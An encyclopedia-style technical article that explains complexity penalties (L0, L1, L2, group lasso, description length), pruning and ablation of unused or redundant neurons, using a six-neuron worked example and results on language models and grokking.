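# Complexity penalties and unused components in neural networks

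## What are complexity penalties and unused components?

A complexity penalty is a term that developers add to a neural network's training loss. It is higher for larger or more intricate sets of parameters, so training favors them only if they improve predictions enough to offset the penalty. An unused component is a part of a network that can be removed without changing the outputs, within a stated tolerance and on a stated set of inputs. The two subjects are related because trained networks usually have more parts than they need, and penalties are one way to reduce the surplus. Another is pruning, which means removing parts from a network, usually after training.

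### What a network is made of

A neural network turns one list of numbers (such as the pixels of an image or codes for pieces of text) into another using many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and another number called a bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as relu(z) = max(0, z), which outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron's output is called its activation, and a ReLU neuron "fires" when its total is above zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters.

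Today's language models are transformers, which carry a long vector for every token (a word or a piece of one) from the first layer to the last. This vector is called the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared communication channel. Each component takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. Attention heads bring in information from the current and earlier positions in the text, while the neurons of the feedforward layers (also called MLP layers) work on one position at a time. Since each component adds to the stream, removing one amounts to dropping one term from a long sum. But components in later layers then receive a different input, which causes most of the difficulties.

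The training loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. For a language model it is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Training nudges every parameter, over and over, in the direction that lowers the loss. With a complexity penalty, training lowers a sum instead:

L(θ) + λ · C(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, C for some measure of complexity, and λ (lambda) for a number the developer picks to set how heavily complexity counts relative to the loss. Suppose C counts the nonzero weights and λ is 0.01. At the best solution, a weight is nonzero only if setting it to zero would raise the loss by at least 0.01. A weight with no influence on the loss would add 0.01 to the penalty without reducing the loss, so the best solution sets it to zero. Other choices of C add up the sizes of the weights,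 count whole neurons, or count the bits needed to describe the network. Which of two networks is simpler can depend on the choice of C.

Pruning can delete individual weights (unstructured pruning) or whole neurons, attention heads or layers (structured pruning). Some developers then train the network further so the remaining parts can adjust.

Ablation is the same operation used as an experiment. A researcher switches a component off, looks at what changes, and switches it on again. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of inputs. The usual reason for preferring the mean, given in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), is that it deletes what varies between inputs and keeps what is constant, so later layers still receive something close to their normal input. Zero may be a value that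 the component never normally outputs. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zero ablation was so aggressive that the extracted submodel needed more components to keep its performance. However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that zeroing did significantly less damage than mean ablation in image-recognition networks.

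A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two requirements for such a claim. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full network's output when everything else is ablated, and complete if removing it from the network destroys the behaviour.

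In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. For example, two neurons span a plane, and three concepts can lie in that plane along directions 120 degrees apart, with some interference between them. Each neuron then responds to more than one concept, so removing it slightly damages several of them. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, suggest that early layers handle few enough patterns for many of them to get their own neuron, whereas higher layers have far more concepts than neurons. If a network is left with fewer neurons, more concepts may therefore share each one.

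### Six neurons on inputs from 0 to 1

A very small network is enough to show why "unused" has several meanings. It has one input x, one layer of six ReLU neurons, and an output that adds up their activations, each multiplied by an output weight:

f(x) = 10·relu(x − 5) + ½·relu(1 − x) + ½·relu(1 − x) + 3·relu(x + 1) − 3·relu(x + 1) + 2·relu(x)

Let all inputs lie between 0 and 1. Then relu(x − 5) is always 0. The two copies of relu(1 − x) each contribute half of 1 − x, and the two copies of relu(x + 1) cancel. The last neuron contributes 2x, so the output is (1 − x) + 2x = 1 + x, a straight line from 1 to 2. The table gives the result of zero ablation for each neuron and for each pair of copies.

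| Removed | Output for x from 0 to 1 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| relu(x − 5) | 1 + x | 0 |
| one relu(1 − x) | 0.5 + 1.5x | 0.5 |
| one relu(1 − x), with the other's weight raised to 1 | 1 + x | 0 |
| both relu(1 − x) | 2x | 1 |
| relu(x + 1) with weight +3 | −2 − 2x | 6 |
| relu(x + 1) with weight −3 | 4 + 4x | 6 |
| both relu(x + 1) | 1 + x | 0 |
| relu(x) | 1 − x | 2 |

Ablating the neurons one at a time would make the two copies of relu(x + 1) seem like the most important parts of the network, three times as important as relu(x), even though they cancel each other out. Mean ablation doesn't help much. If the inputs are spread evenly over the range, the largest changes shrink to 1.5 for a cancelling neuron, 1 for relu(x) and 0.25 for a half copy, but the order stays the same.

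Duplication and cancellation are both cases where two neurons with identical incoming weights and biases can merge into one, whose output weight is the sum of theirs. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) states this rule for small networks with a different nonlinearity, but it also holds for ReLUs. For the half copies, the merged neuron's output weight is ½ + ½ = 1. For the cancelling pair, it is 3 − 3 = 0, so the merged neuron can be removed too. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, call these arrangements duplicate groups and zero groups. They add a third freedom, scale. Since 2·relu(x) equals 0.02·relu(100x), a small output weight doesn't necessarily mean that a neuron contributes little.

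A cancelling pair with weights of +300 and −300 produces the same output as one with +3 and −3, or as no pair at all. The loss is therefore the same for all three, and only the penalty pushes training toward one of them.

That leaves relu(x), which looked indispensable, because without it the output falls where it should rise. Yet on inputs from 0 to 1,

relu(x) = ½·relu(x + 1) − ½·relu(1 − x).

The contribution of relu(x) is unique only while the other output weights stay fixed, so anyone who is free to change them can delete relu(x) as well. Raising the +3 to +4 and lowering both half copies to zero gives 4(x + 1) − 3(x + 1) = x + 1, the same output as before. The two remaining copies are the pair that the table showed to be pure waste. Merging them leaves a single neuron, relu(x + 1) with an output weight of 1, which replaces all six.

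This works because every neuron except relu(x − 5) stays on the straight part of its ReLU throughout the range. Outside the range the two networks differ: at x = 2 the original outputs 4 and the single neuron outputs 3. In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) call two networks like these locally equivalent on a domain, meaning that they give the same output for every input in it. Their algorithm uses an exact solver to find neurons that never fire or always fire on the domain. It deletes those that never fire and merges those that always fire where their incoming weights are linearly dependent.

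### Unused on what, and within what tolerance?

The neuron relu(x − 5) is unused on inputs from 0 to 1, but at x = 6, removing it changes the network's output from 22 to 12. A neuron such as relu(0·x − 1) can't fire on any input. Researchers tend to call both "dead" because a test on a finite set of inputs can't distinguish them. Voita and colleagues found that many neurons in OPT, a family of open language models, stayed inactive across more than 20 million tokens of varied text. They left open whether those neurons could never fire or would fire on patterns too rare to appear in that text.

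The choice of inputs matters more when the first sample is small. In the models that *Sharing Matters* (2024) examines, fewer than 10% of the neurons that were inactive on one example stayed inactive across the whole test set. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) studied two recent open models and accumulated evidence over a thousand steps of data at a time. Nearly every neuron that counted as dead on one dataset also counted as dead on the others, which ranged from web text to code and mathematics. The researchers call this check preliminary, and they counted neurons as dead if their activation and learning signal were very weak, even if they weren't strictly silent. The two results are compatible because silence on one sentence is very weak evidence that a neuron is idle, while silence on several large and different datasets is much stronger evidence. However, none of those datasets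 was built to set off a rare trigger.

Whether a component counts as unused also depends on how much change in the output is acceptable. If a change of 0.5 is acceptable, each half copy of relu(1 − x) is unused when tested individually, but removing both changes the output by up to 1. So a set of components can be needed even if each one is unused when tested alone.

It also matters how one measures the change. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare an altered network with the original by the squared difference between their outputs, averaged over a dataset of n inputs:

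(1/n) · Σ ‖f_altered(x) − f_original(x)‖²

By this measure, removing one half copy has an effect of about 0.08 on inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 inputs, of which 999 lie in that range and one is x = 6. Deleting relu(x − 5) changes nothing on the 999 and changes the last output by 10, so the average squared change is 100/1,000 = 0.1. The measure therefore gives roughly equal values for a small change on ordinary inputs and a large change on one input in a thousand. That may be acceptable for compressing a model, but it surely isn't for finding out whether the model ever does something dangerous.

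### When the other components respond

In the six-neuron network, no neuron takes input from another, so removing one doesn't change the outputs of the rest. In deeper networks, one neuron can fully back up another. For example, two neurons might have outputs a and b, both equal to 1, from which a later layer computes 1 − relu(1 − a − b). The result is 1 with both neurons in place, still 1 if either is removed, and 0 if both are. Each neuron therefore looks unused when tested alone, even though the pair is essential. Chen and colleagues call this an OR gate and show that the standard methods, which corrupt components and keep those that matter, recover such a gate only partly or not at all. The half copies of relu(1 − x) form what they call an ADDER gate, where removing any one component visibly changes the output. The components in both gates are redundant rather than unused, because they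 do work that others also do or can take over.

Experiments on language models repeatedly found behavior that resembled a backup. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when the experimenters ablated one layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head that contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct token. Ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2, so the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3.

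In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the missing 0.3 was already being subtracted before the head was removed, so no repair is needed to explain it. For example, a later component might take the head's output as input and subtract 0.3 whenever the head adds 0.5. Removing the head would also stop the subtraction, so the net loss would be 0.2. They call such a component a counterweight.

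To distinguish counterweights from backups that switch on only when a signal becomes weak enough, researchers gradually weakened the signal of one or two central neurons in four language models while the models judged statements true or false. The contribution of most downstream components changed linearly, with no threshold at which a backup switched on. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. That share is weak evidence about whole networks, because the candidates all came from a search for components linked to words for truth and falsehood. The linear relationship held only within the range of signals that occur naturally.

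The finding still complicates the meaning of "unused". Some of these components had no effect in the intact model but began to matter once the central signal was gone. A test on the intact network would classify them as removable, but this might no longer be true after the next removal. A claim that a component is unused is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs, the tolerance, which other components stay in place, and whether their weights can be adjusted.

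### Why anyone wants them gone

The most obvious reason to penalize complexity is that a network with fewer active parts needs less memory and arithmetic. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a penalty that left over 30% of feedforward neurons inactive improved both speed and memory use.

Another is generalisation, or how well a network does on inputs it did not see in training. The weight of 10 on relu(x − 5) has no effect on training inputs from 0 to 1, so its value is an accident of how training began, but it does affect the output for any input above 5. Bushnaq and colleagues make a similar case for weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Weights that respond only to variation absent from the training data drift towards zero, so such variation doesn't affect the network's output when it does appear. They don't think surplus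 parameters are harmful in themselves, however. The theory they draw on predicts that networks with fewer *effective* parameters generalise better, and a network can have few effective parameters even if its total number of parameters is large.

Removing unused components may also make a network easier to read. Bushnaq and colleagues reason that parts with no effect on the output hide the structure that does affect it. They present this as an intuition and support it with a proof that certain redundancies in ReLU networks can be converted into missing connections. The intuition is clearly right for the six-neuron network, where a reader has to notice a cancellation and a duplication before seeing the straight line that is obvious in relu(x + 1).

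The last motive is assurance. An audit examines a model, by testing, inspection or proof, to establish what it will and will not do. A proof about a ReLU network may have to consider each neuron both on and off, which means up to 64 combinations for six neurons. A neuron that is always on or always off has only one state to consider, and Serra and colleagues note that earlier work had already used such neurons to speed up proofs of robustness.

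Readability and assurance together suggest that a network without idle parts is easier to check, but this claim needs testing. The small example supports it, since one neuron is easier to check than six, but also shows how it could fail. At x = 6, the single neuron outputs 7 and the original network outputs 22. An auditor who examined only the single neuron would miss the output of 22, which is a serious problem only if the developer deploys the original network.

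## How do penalties during training set parameters to zero?

Some penalties set parameters to zero, while others only make them smaller. For example, suppose a single weight w has loss ½(w − a)², so that training without a penalty would settle at w = a, and let the penalty strength λ be 0.5. The L2 penalty is proportional to the square of the weight, the L1 penalty is proportional to its absolute value, and the L0 penalty is the same for every nonzero weight and zero otherwise.

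| Penalty | Added cost | Best w if a = 0.3 | Best w if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | ½λw² | 0.2 | 1.33 |
| L1 | λ times the absolute value of w | 0 | 1.5 |
| L0 | λ if w is not zero | 0 | 2 |

Under L2, the sum of the loss and the penalty is lowest where w − a + λw = 0, so w = a/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.5, both weights shrink by a factor of 1.5, and neither reaches zero, because the penalty's pull, λw, weakens as the weight shrinks. If a is 0.3, at w = 0.01 the penalty pulls the weight toward zero with a force of only 0.005, while the loss pulls it toward a with a force of 0.29.

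L1 pulls a weight toward zero with a force of λ, whatever the weight's size. At w = 0, the loss pulls the weight toward a with a force of |a|. If |a| is less than λ, the weight stays at zero. Otherwise, it settles λ short of a. L1 therefore removes the weak weight, but it also shrinks the strong one by 0.5, which raises the loss by 0.125.

With an L0 penalty, keeping a weight at a adds 0.5 to the loss, while setting it to zero adds ½a², which is 0.045 for the weak weight and 2 for the strong one. The minimum loss therefore has the weak weight at zero and the strong one at its original value. The strong weight doesn't shrink because the L0 penalty is the same for every nonzero weight.

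### Getting exact zeros out of L1

In practice, plain gradient descent doesn't quite reach the zeros that L1 promises. The pull of the penalty changes direction at zero, so the weight keeps stepping over it. With a = 0.3 and a step size of 0.1, a weight at 0.02 moves to −0.002, then to 0.078, and never comes to rest. The usual remedy is soft thresholding. Each step first follows the loss alone, then moves the weight towards zero by the step size η times λ, stopping at zero if it would otherwise cross:

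w ← sign(w) · max(|w| − ηλ, 0)

The loss gradient moves the weight from 0.02 to 0.048. Subtracting the threshold of 0.05 would take it past zero, so the weight becomes exactly 0. The next gradient step raises it to 0.03, which is still below the threshold, so it returns to 0.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this method for a small classifier that recognises AI-written text from a language model's activations. The researchers trained it with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. When they tried Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, the number of nonzero weights levelled off while still high, however large they made λ. The number of weights that a penalty sets to zero can therefore depend on the optimiser.

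### Random gates for L0

An L0 penalty is harder to train with because it is the same for every nonzero value of a weight. Its derivative there is zero, so gradient descent follows only the loss. For one weight, it is easy to compare keeping it with setting it to zero, but a network with n weights has 2ⁿ possible sets of nonzero weights.

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, turn the choice into a probability. They write each weight as θ̃·z, where θ̃ is an ordinary trainable number and z is a gate that multiplies it by 0 or 1. The gate is open with probability π, and training adjusts π. In the one-weight example with θ̃ = a, the average total cost is

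(1 − π)·½a² + π·λ

For a = 2 this equals 2 − 1.5π, which is lowest when the gate is always open. For a = 0.3 it equals 0.045 + 0.455π, which is lowest when the gate is always closed. These results are the same as under L0, but the expression now changes smoothly with π.

A large network has too many combinations of gates to average over, so training has to work with random draws. Since each drawn gate is either 0 or 1, a tiny change in π doesn't normally alter the draw or its loss, and there is still no gradient to follow. The solution that Louizos and colleagues propose is a gate that can also take values in between, called a hard concrete gate. Each gate has one trainable number, log α, which makes it more likely to be open or closed. At every training step, the computer does the following for each gate:

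1. It draws a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. It computes s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β). The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β, set to 2/3, controls how strongly s crowds towards the two ends.
3. It stretches the range slightly, to s̄ = 1.2s − 0.1, which lies between −0.1 and 1.1.
4. It clips the result, so that z = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

Stretching and clipping set the gate to exactly 0 when s is below 1/12 and to exactly 1 when s is above 11/12. Between those values, a small change in log α changes z and therefore the loss, so training has a gradient. The penalty is λ times the probability that the gate isn't zero. With these settings, that probability is about sigmoid(log α + 1.6), which is 83% for log α = 0 and 20% for log α = −3. After training, the network uses sigmoid(log α) in place of the random s, which sets every gate whose log α is below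 about −2.4 to 0.

An older shortcut, the straight-through estimator, keeps the gates at 0 or 1 when computing the loss but treats the jump between them as a straight line when computing gradients. Louizos and colleagues object that this gives biased gradients, and the one-weight example shows how. When θ̃ and a are both 2, opening the gate lowers the loss from 2 to 0, so the true slope in π is −2. The estimator instead uses the derivative of ½(2z − 2)², which is −4 if the gate is closed and 0 if it is open, or −4(1 − π) on average. With the penalty of 0.5 for an open gate included, training settles at π = 0.875, although the best solution keeps the gate always open.

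*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares hard concrete gates, on a toy language task, with a method that keeps only the largest weights at each training step. The gates gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. Under strong penalties, training often switched off all the model's weights, after which the model could learn nothing more, so the researchers set a minimum value for the penalty.

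The size of λ is also awkward to choose, because a developer usually has a target size in mind and can't tell in advance which λ will produce it. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore replaces the plain fee with a penalty on missing the target:

λ₁(m̄ − ρ) + λ₂(m̄ − ρ)²

Here m̄ is the share of components that the gates keep, and ρ is the share the developer wants to keep. *Accelerating Dense LLMs via L0-regularized Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a similar method to control hard concrete gates that select columns of a language model's weight matrices.

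### Removing whole neurons and channels

Scattered zeros save little time on ordinary hardware, so many penalties are designed to remove whole neurons instead. Gates make this easy because all the weights leaving a neuron can share one gate. Louizos and colleagues apply the penalty once for every weight a gate controls, which affects which pixels and neurons training removes. They tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits, with 784 input pixels and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. Each pixel's gate controls 300 weights, and training kept only 219 pixels. Each gate in the last hidden layer controls 10 weights, and all 100 of those neurons survived. With λ set separately for each layer, 266 pixels, 88 neurons in the first hidden layer and 33 in the second remained, and the error rose from 1.4% to 1.8%.

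Group lasso does the same job without gates. It adds up, over all groups of weights, the length of each group's weight vector (the square root of the sum of squares). For one group with loss ½‖w − a‖², the solution is soft thresholding applied to the length:

w = a · max(0, 1 − λ/‖a‖)

With λ = 0.5, the pair a = (0.3, 0.4) has a length of 0.5, so both weights become zero. The pair (0.3, 2) shrinks to about (0.23, 1.51), whereas L1 would give (0, 1.5). A weak weight therefore stays nonzero if it belongs to the same neuron as a strong one.

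*Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a simpler method for image-recognition networks, whose neurons are grouped into channels that each apply one filter across the whole image. Most of these networks already use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread, multiplies it by a trainable scaling factor and adds a trainable shift. Network slimming puts an L1 penalty on the scaling factors alone. After training, it deletes the channels with the smallest factors and trains the remaining network further to recover lost accuracy.

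On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, network slimming removed 70% of the channels and 88.5% of the parameters of a network called VGGNet, while its error fell from 6.34% to 6.20%. Other networks shrank less. Removing 60% of the channels of ResNet-164 removed only 35% of its parameters, and on the harder CIFAR-100 its error rose from 23.37% to 23.91%. The original method trained the channels' scaling factors with subgradient steps, which left them near zero, so it needed a cutoff to decide which channels to remove. *A Proximal Algorithm for Network Slimming* (2023) applies soft thresholding to the factors instead.

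Liu and colleagues point out that the scaling factors would mean little without the normalisation. Training could then halve a factor and double the weights before it, which would reduce the penalty without changing the output.

### How L2 can delete neurons after all

ReLU neurons have the same freedom, as the earlier example of 2·relu(x) and 0.02·relu(100x) showed, and it changes what L2 does to them. Doubling a neuron's incoming weight u (and any bias) while halving its output weight v leaves its output unchanged. Apart from the signs, only the product c = |u|·|v| matters. The L2 penalty on the two weights is ½λ(u² + v²), which depends on how the neuron divides c between them:

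½(u² + v²) = |u|·|v| + ½(|u| − |v|)²

The last term is zero when the two weights are equally large, so the smallest possible penalty for a product c is λc. For 2·relu(x), the penalty before multiplying by λ is 2.5 for the weights 1 and 2, about 5,000 for 100 and 0.02, and 2, the minimum, when both weights equal √2. Since this minimum is proportional to c rather than c², L2 on both weights acts like L1 on the neuron. If the product uv replaces w in the one-weight example, the solutions are 0 and 1.5, as in the L1 row of the table.

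The pull of L2 still fades near zero, as described earlier, but here the opposing pull of the loss fades too, because the loss gradient for u is proportional to v and the gradient for v is proportional to u. With a = 0.3, λ = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, two small and equal weights each lose about 2% per step. After 1,000 steps they are around two billionths of their starting size, which is practically but not exactly zero.

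*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) proves the equivalence for networks with one hidden layer and any number of inputs, with the length of the incoming weight vector replacing |u|. With several outputs, the L2 penalty becomes equivalent to a group lasso penalty. The analysis is more complicated in deeper networks because, as *PathProx* (2022) notes, a weight between two hidden layers is an output weight for one neuron and an input weight for the next.

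The result also predicts what L2 would do to the six-neuron network from the previous section. The neuron relu(x − 5) never fires on the training inputs, so its weights shrink towards zero. The cancelling pair adds to the penalty without affecting the output, so its weights shrink towards zero too. But the two half copies of relu(1 − x) have exactly the same total penalty as one merged neuron, because ½ + ½ = 1, so L2 does not favour merging them, whereas an L0 penalty on each neuron would. L2 can therefore remove unused neurons and still leave redundant ones. Neyshabur and colleagues show that with n training examples there is always a best solution with at most n + 1 neurons, however wide the network, but other equally good solutions may contain more.

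Some methods exploit the equivalence deliberately. *spred* (2022) replaces each weight with a product of two factors and applies L2 to both, which solves the L1 problem with ordinary gradient descent and no thresholding. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) extends this to D factors. When the factors have equal magnitudes, their squares add up to D·|w|^(2/D), so with three factors the penalty on a weight of 8 is only four times the penalty on a weight of 1. The penalty becomes more like L0 because it penalizes large weights less relative to small ones. Depth can have the same effect unintentionally. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) derives an exponent of 2/L for L-layer networks built from parallel subnetworks.

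The same argument applies to matrices. A matrix acts along independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. If a network uses two matrices A and B only through their product ABᵀ, then L2 on both acts like an L1 penalty on the singular values of the product. Transformers contain such pairs, because each attention head multiplies its query and key matrices together. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) works out a simple linear case, in which singular values below λ become zero and the others drop by λ. With λ = 0.5, singular values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 become 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A single matrix under the same penalty would keep all five nonzero, each divided by 1.5.

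Kobayashi and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two penalties shrinks exponentially during training, so the pressure towards low rank starts long before training ends. How much rank a real model loses depends on the penalty's strength. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports nearly full-rank attention matrices at the common weight decay setting of 0.1.

Developers can also penalise rank on purpose so that later compression does less harm. *SLORR* (2026) tests this on a language model with 135 million parameters and measures perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Before compression, the penalised model was slightly worse, with a perplexity of 20.79 against 20.03. After the transformer blocks were compressed to 70% of their parameters, perplexity was 24.55 with the penalty and 120.20 without it. At 50%, it rose to 101 even with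 the penalty.

### Charging for bits

All these penalties need someone to decide what counts as complex and how heavily to weigh it. The minimum description length principle answers both questions with one unit, the bit. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the training data to a receiver who doesn't have it. The sender can transmit a model first and then use the model's predictions to compress the data. An outcome to which the model gives a probability of ¼ takes 2 bits, and in general a probability q takes −log₂ q bits. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) writes the total length of the message as

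|H| + |D:H|

where |H| is the number of bits needed to state the model and |D:H| is the number needed for the data once the receiver has the model. The second term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, added up over the data. The first is a complexity penalty, and λ disappears because both terms are already in bits.

Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied this principle to neural networks in 1993, in *Keeping the neural networks simple by minimizing the description length of the weights*. Their idea was to state each weight only as precisely as the task requires. Suppose that the sender and receiver agree beforehand that weights follow a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. Stating a weight with mean μ and remaining uncertainty σ then costs

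ln(1/σ) + ½(μ² + σ² − 1)

in nats, a unit worth about 1.44 bits. A weight that has to equal 1 to within about 0.01 costs 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits. If the value of a weight makes no difference to the loss, the sender can leave it as uncertain as it was at the start, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, and the cost is zero. The term ½μ² is the L2 penalty, so L2 is part of this code, without the charge for precision.

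Variational dropout is a related training method. It multiplies each weight by random noise, learns how much noise the weight can tolerate, and after training deletes the weights whose noise is much larger than their value. In a comparison reported by Louizos and colleagues, a version of this method reduced the digit-reading network from 784, 300 and 100 units to 512, 114 and 72, with an error of 1.8%. They also interpret their own L0 penalty as a code in which every active weight takes the same number of nats to encode. That number was 0.1 in the digit experiment with a single λ, while the equivalent figure is 1 in the Akaike information criterion, an older rule for choosing between statistical models.

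The raw number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity because a single weight written to a thousand decimal places could store a thousand digits of memorised data. The L0 penalty would be the same for that weight as for a weight of 1, and the extra digits would hardly affect the L1 or L2 penalty. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* calls this information smuggling and argues for description length partly because it penalises the practice.

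The parameter count can also overstate a network's complexity. Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on handwritten digits, without any explicit penalty. A network with 32 hidden neurons fitted the training data perfectly, but the error on new digits kept falling as they added neurons, even once the network had more parameters than training examples. The error also kept falling when they randomly changed 5% of the labels. If the parameter count determined complexity, the extra neurons should only have made it easier to memorise chance patterns in the training data. The researchers suggest that training itself favours solutions with small weights, and that the size of the weights limits complexity more than their number does. The experiments rule out the parameter count as the relevant measure for these networks, but they don't establish which measure should replace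 it.

### L1 in recent language models

The clearest recent results from language-model training come from a penalty on activations, not weights. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* adds the average absolute activation of the feedforward neurons to the loss, multiplied by a small coefficient. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 neurons in each feedforward layer, an average of 911 neurons per layer were active on each token without the penalty. With a coefficient of 0.00002, the average fell to 29. Mean accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks fell from 46.4% to 46.2%, and the loss rose by about 2%, from 2.255 to 2.297.

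The method reduces accuracy somewhat more than these numbers show, because it needs ReLU neurons, and the same model scored 47.1% with SiLU, a smoother function used in many current language models. There also seems to be little room for stronger penalties. The researchers report essentially no drop in accuracy up to a coefficient of 0.00003, but their appendix gives 44.8% at that setting, about 1.5 points below the unpenalised model.

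A neuron that is silent on most tokens still has all its weights, so the penalty mainly saves computation. But it also silences some neurons altogether. L1 pushes activations down, and once a ReLU neuron's total input is below zero on every token, its gradient is zero and training can't bring it back. More than 30% of neurons became inactive this way, where a neuron counted as dead if it stayed silent for a whole training step of about a million tokens. Mixing fresh random noise into the weights of dead neurons after every step left almost none dead. The average number of active neurons was still 29, and accuracy was 46.6%.

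Averages also don't show how much the number of active neurons varies from token to token. At the strongest penalty tested, tokens activated less than one neuron per layer on average, but a small fraction activated several hundred.

*FactorEngram* (2026) adds an L1 penalty to the pretraining loss of a language model with a separate memory module, so that each short pattern of text uses only a few entries of a shared dictionary. The penalty applies only to the coefficients that select those entries, so the rest of the network can remain as dense as before.

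## Does weight decay clear out what a network does not use?

Under plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to an L2 penalty, so in theory it drives unused neurons towards zero but can leave redundant ones in place, as the previous section showed. In practice, the result depends on how fast the weights shrink and on what else is changing them. The clearest example of weight decay removing something comes from small networks that learned a kind of addition.

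### Two solutions to one task

Some networks fit their training data perfectly but do badly on new data for thousands more steps, then suddenly do well on new data too. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 and called it grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, with a weight decay of 1. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs took about 10,000 epochs (passes over the training data) to approach 100%.

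At first the network memorises the answers to individual training pairs, which is no help with any other pair. Later it uses a method that works for all of them. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113. Identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y then give the sine and cosine for a + b. Each candidate answer c receives a score that adds up, over several frequencies,

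cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer to 100 + 20, which is 7, scores 5, while 8 scores about −2. One frequency would not separate the right answer clearly enough from the wrong ones. With frequency 14 alone, the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer's 1. With all five, it scores 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

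Nanda and colleagues tracked the two solutions by ablating frequencies from the network's output during training. They kept only the five frequencies to measure how well the Fourier method worked by itself, and removed only those five to measure, from the loss on the training pairs, how well the network could still do by memorisation. Memorisation was complete by epoch 1,400. Over the next 8,000 epochs the Fourier circuit grew and the network relied less on memorisation, although the loss on unseen pairs stayed high. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, which they call the cleanup phase, the sum of squared weights and the loss on unseen pairs both fell sharply. The network had therefore learned the general method well before its accuracy improved, and the sudden improvement came while weight decay was removing the memorised solution.

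The cleanup runs about as fast as it would under weight decay alone. With the learning rate of 0.001 used here, a weight that nothing else is changing gets multiplied by 0.999 at each step. Each epoch was a single step, so over the 4,600 epochs of cleanup such a weight would shrink to 1% of its size.

At the end of training, at least 433 of the 512 feedforward neurons each closely followed a single frequency, so most of the layer was still in use. But the matrix that turns the neurons' activations into scores had only about ten directions left, a sine and a cosine for each frequency the neurons followed. A search for unused neurons would therefore have missed most of the simplification. The cleanup was not quite complete, because deleting all other frequencies from the trained network's output lowered its already tiny loss of 0.00000024 by 70%.

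The type of penalty also mattered. Networks trained without regularisation did not grok, and neither did networks trained with an L1 penalty at any of three strengths. Nanda and colleagues speculate that L1 favours computation in few neurons, while the Fourier method needs many. The comparison isn't entirely fair to L1, because they added it to the loss but applied weight decay as a separate step. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did lead to grokking at moderate rates, but it left the network's input matrix much less concentrated on a few frequencies. A network can therefore find a general solution without a comparable cleanup.

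### Why the memorised solution loses out

Even after a network gets every training pair right, it can lower its loss by making the scores of the right answers larger. This takes larger weights, which weight decay counteracts. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that which circuit the network ends up using depends on each circuit's efficiency, meaning how large a score it produces for a given parameter norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). If the Fourier circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, training first builds the memorising circuit and later shifts weight away from it.

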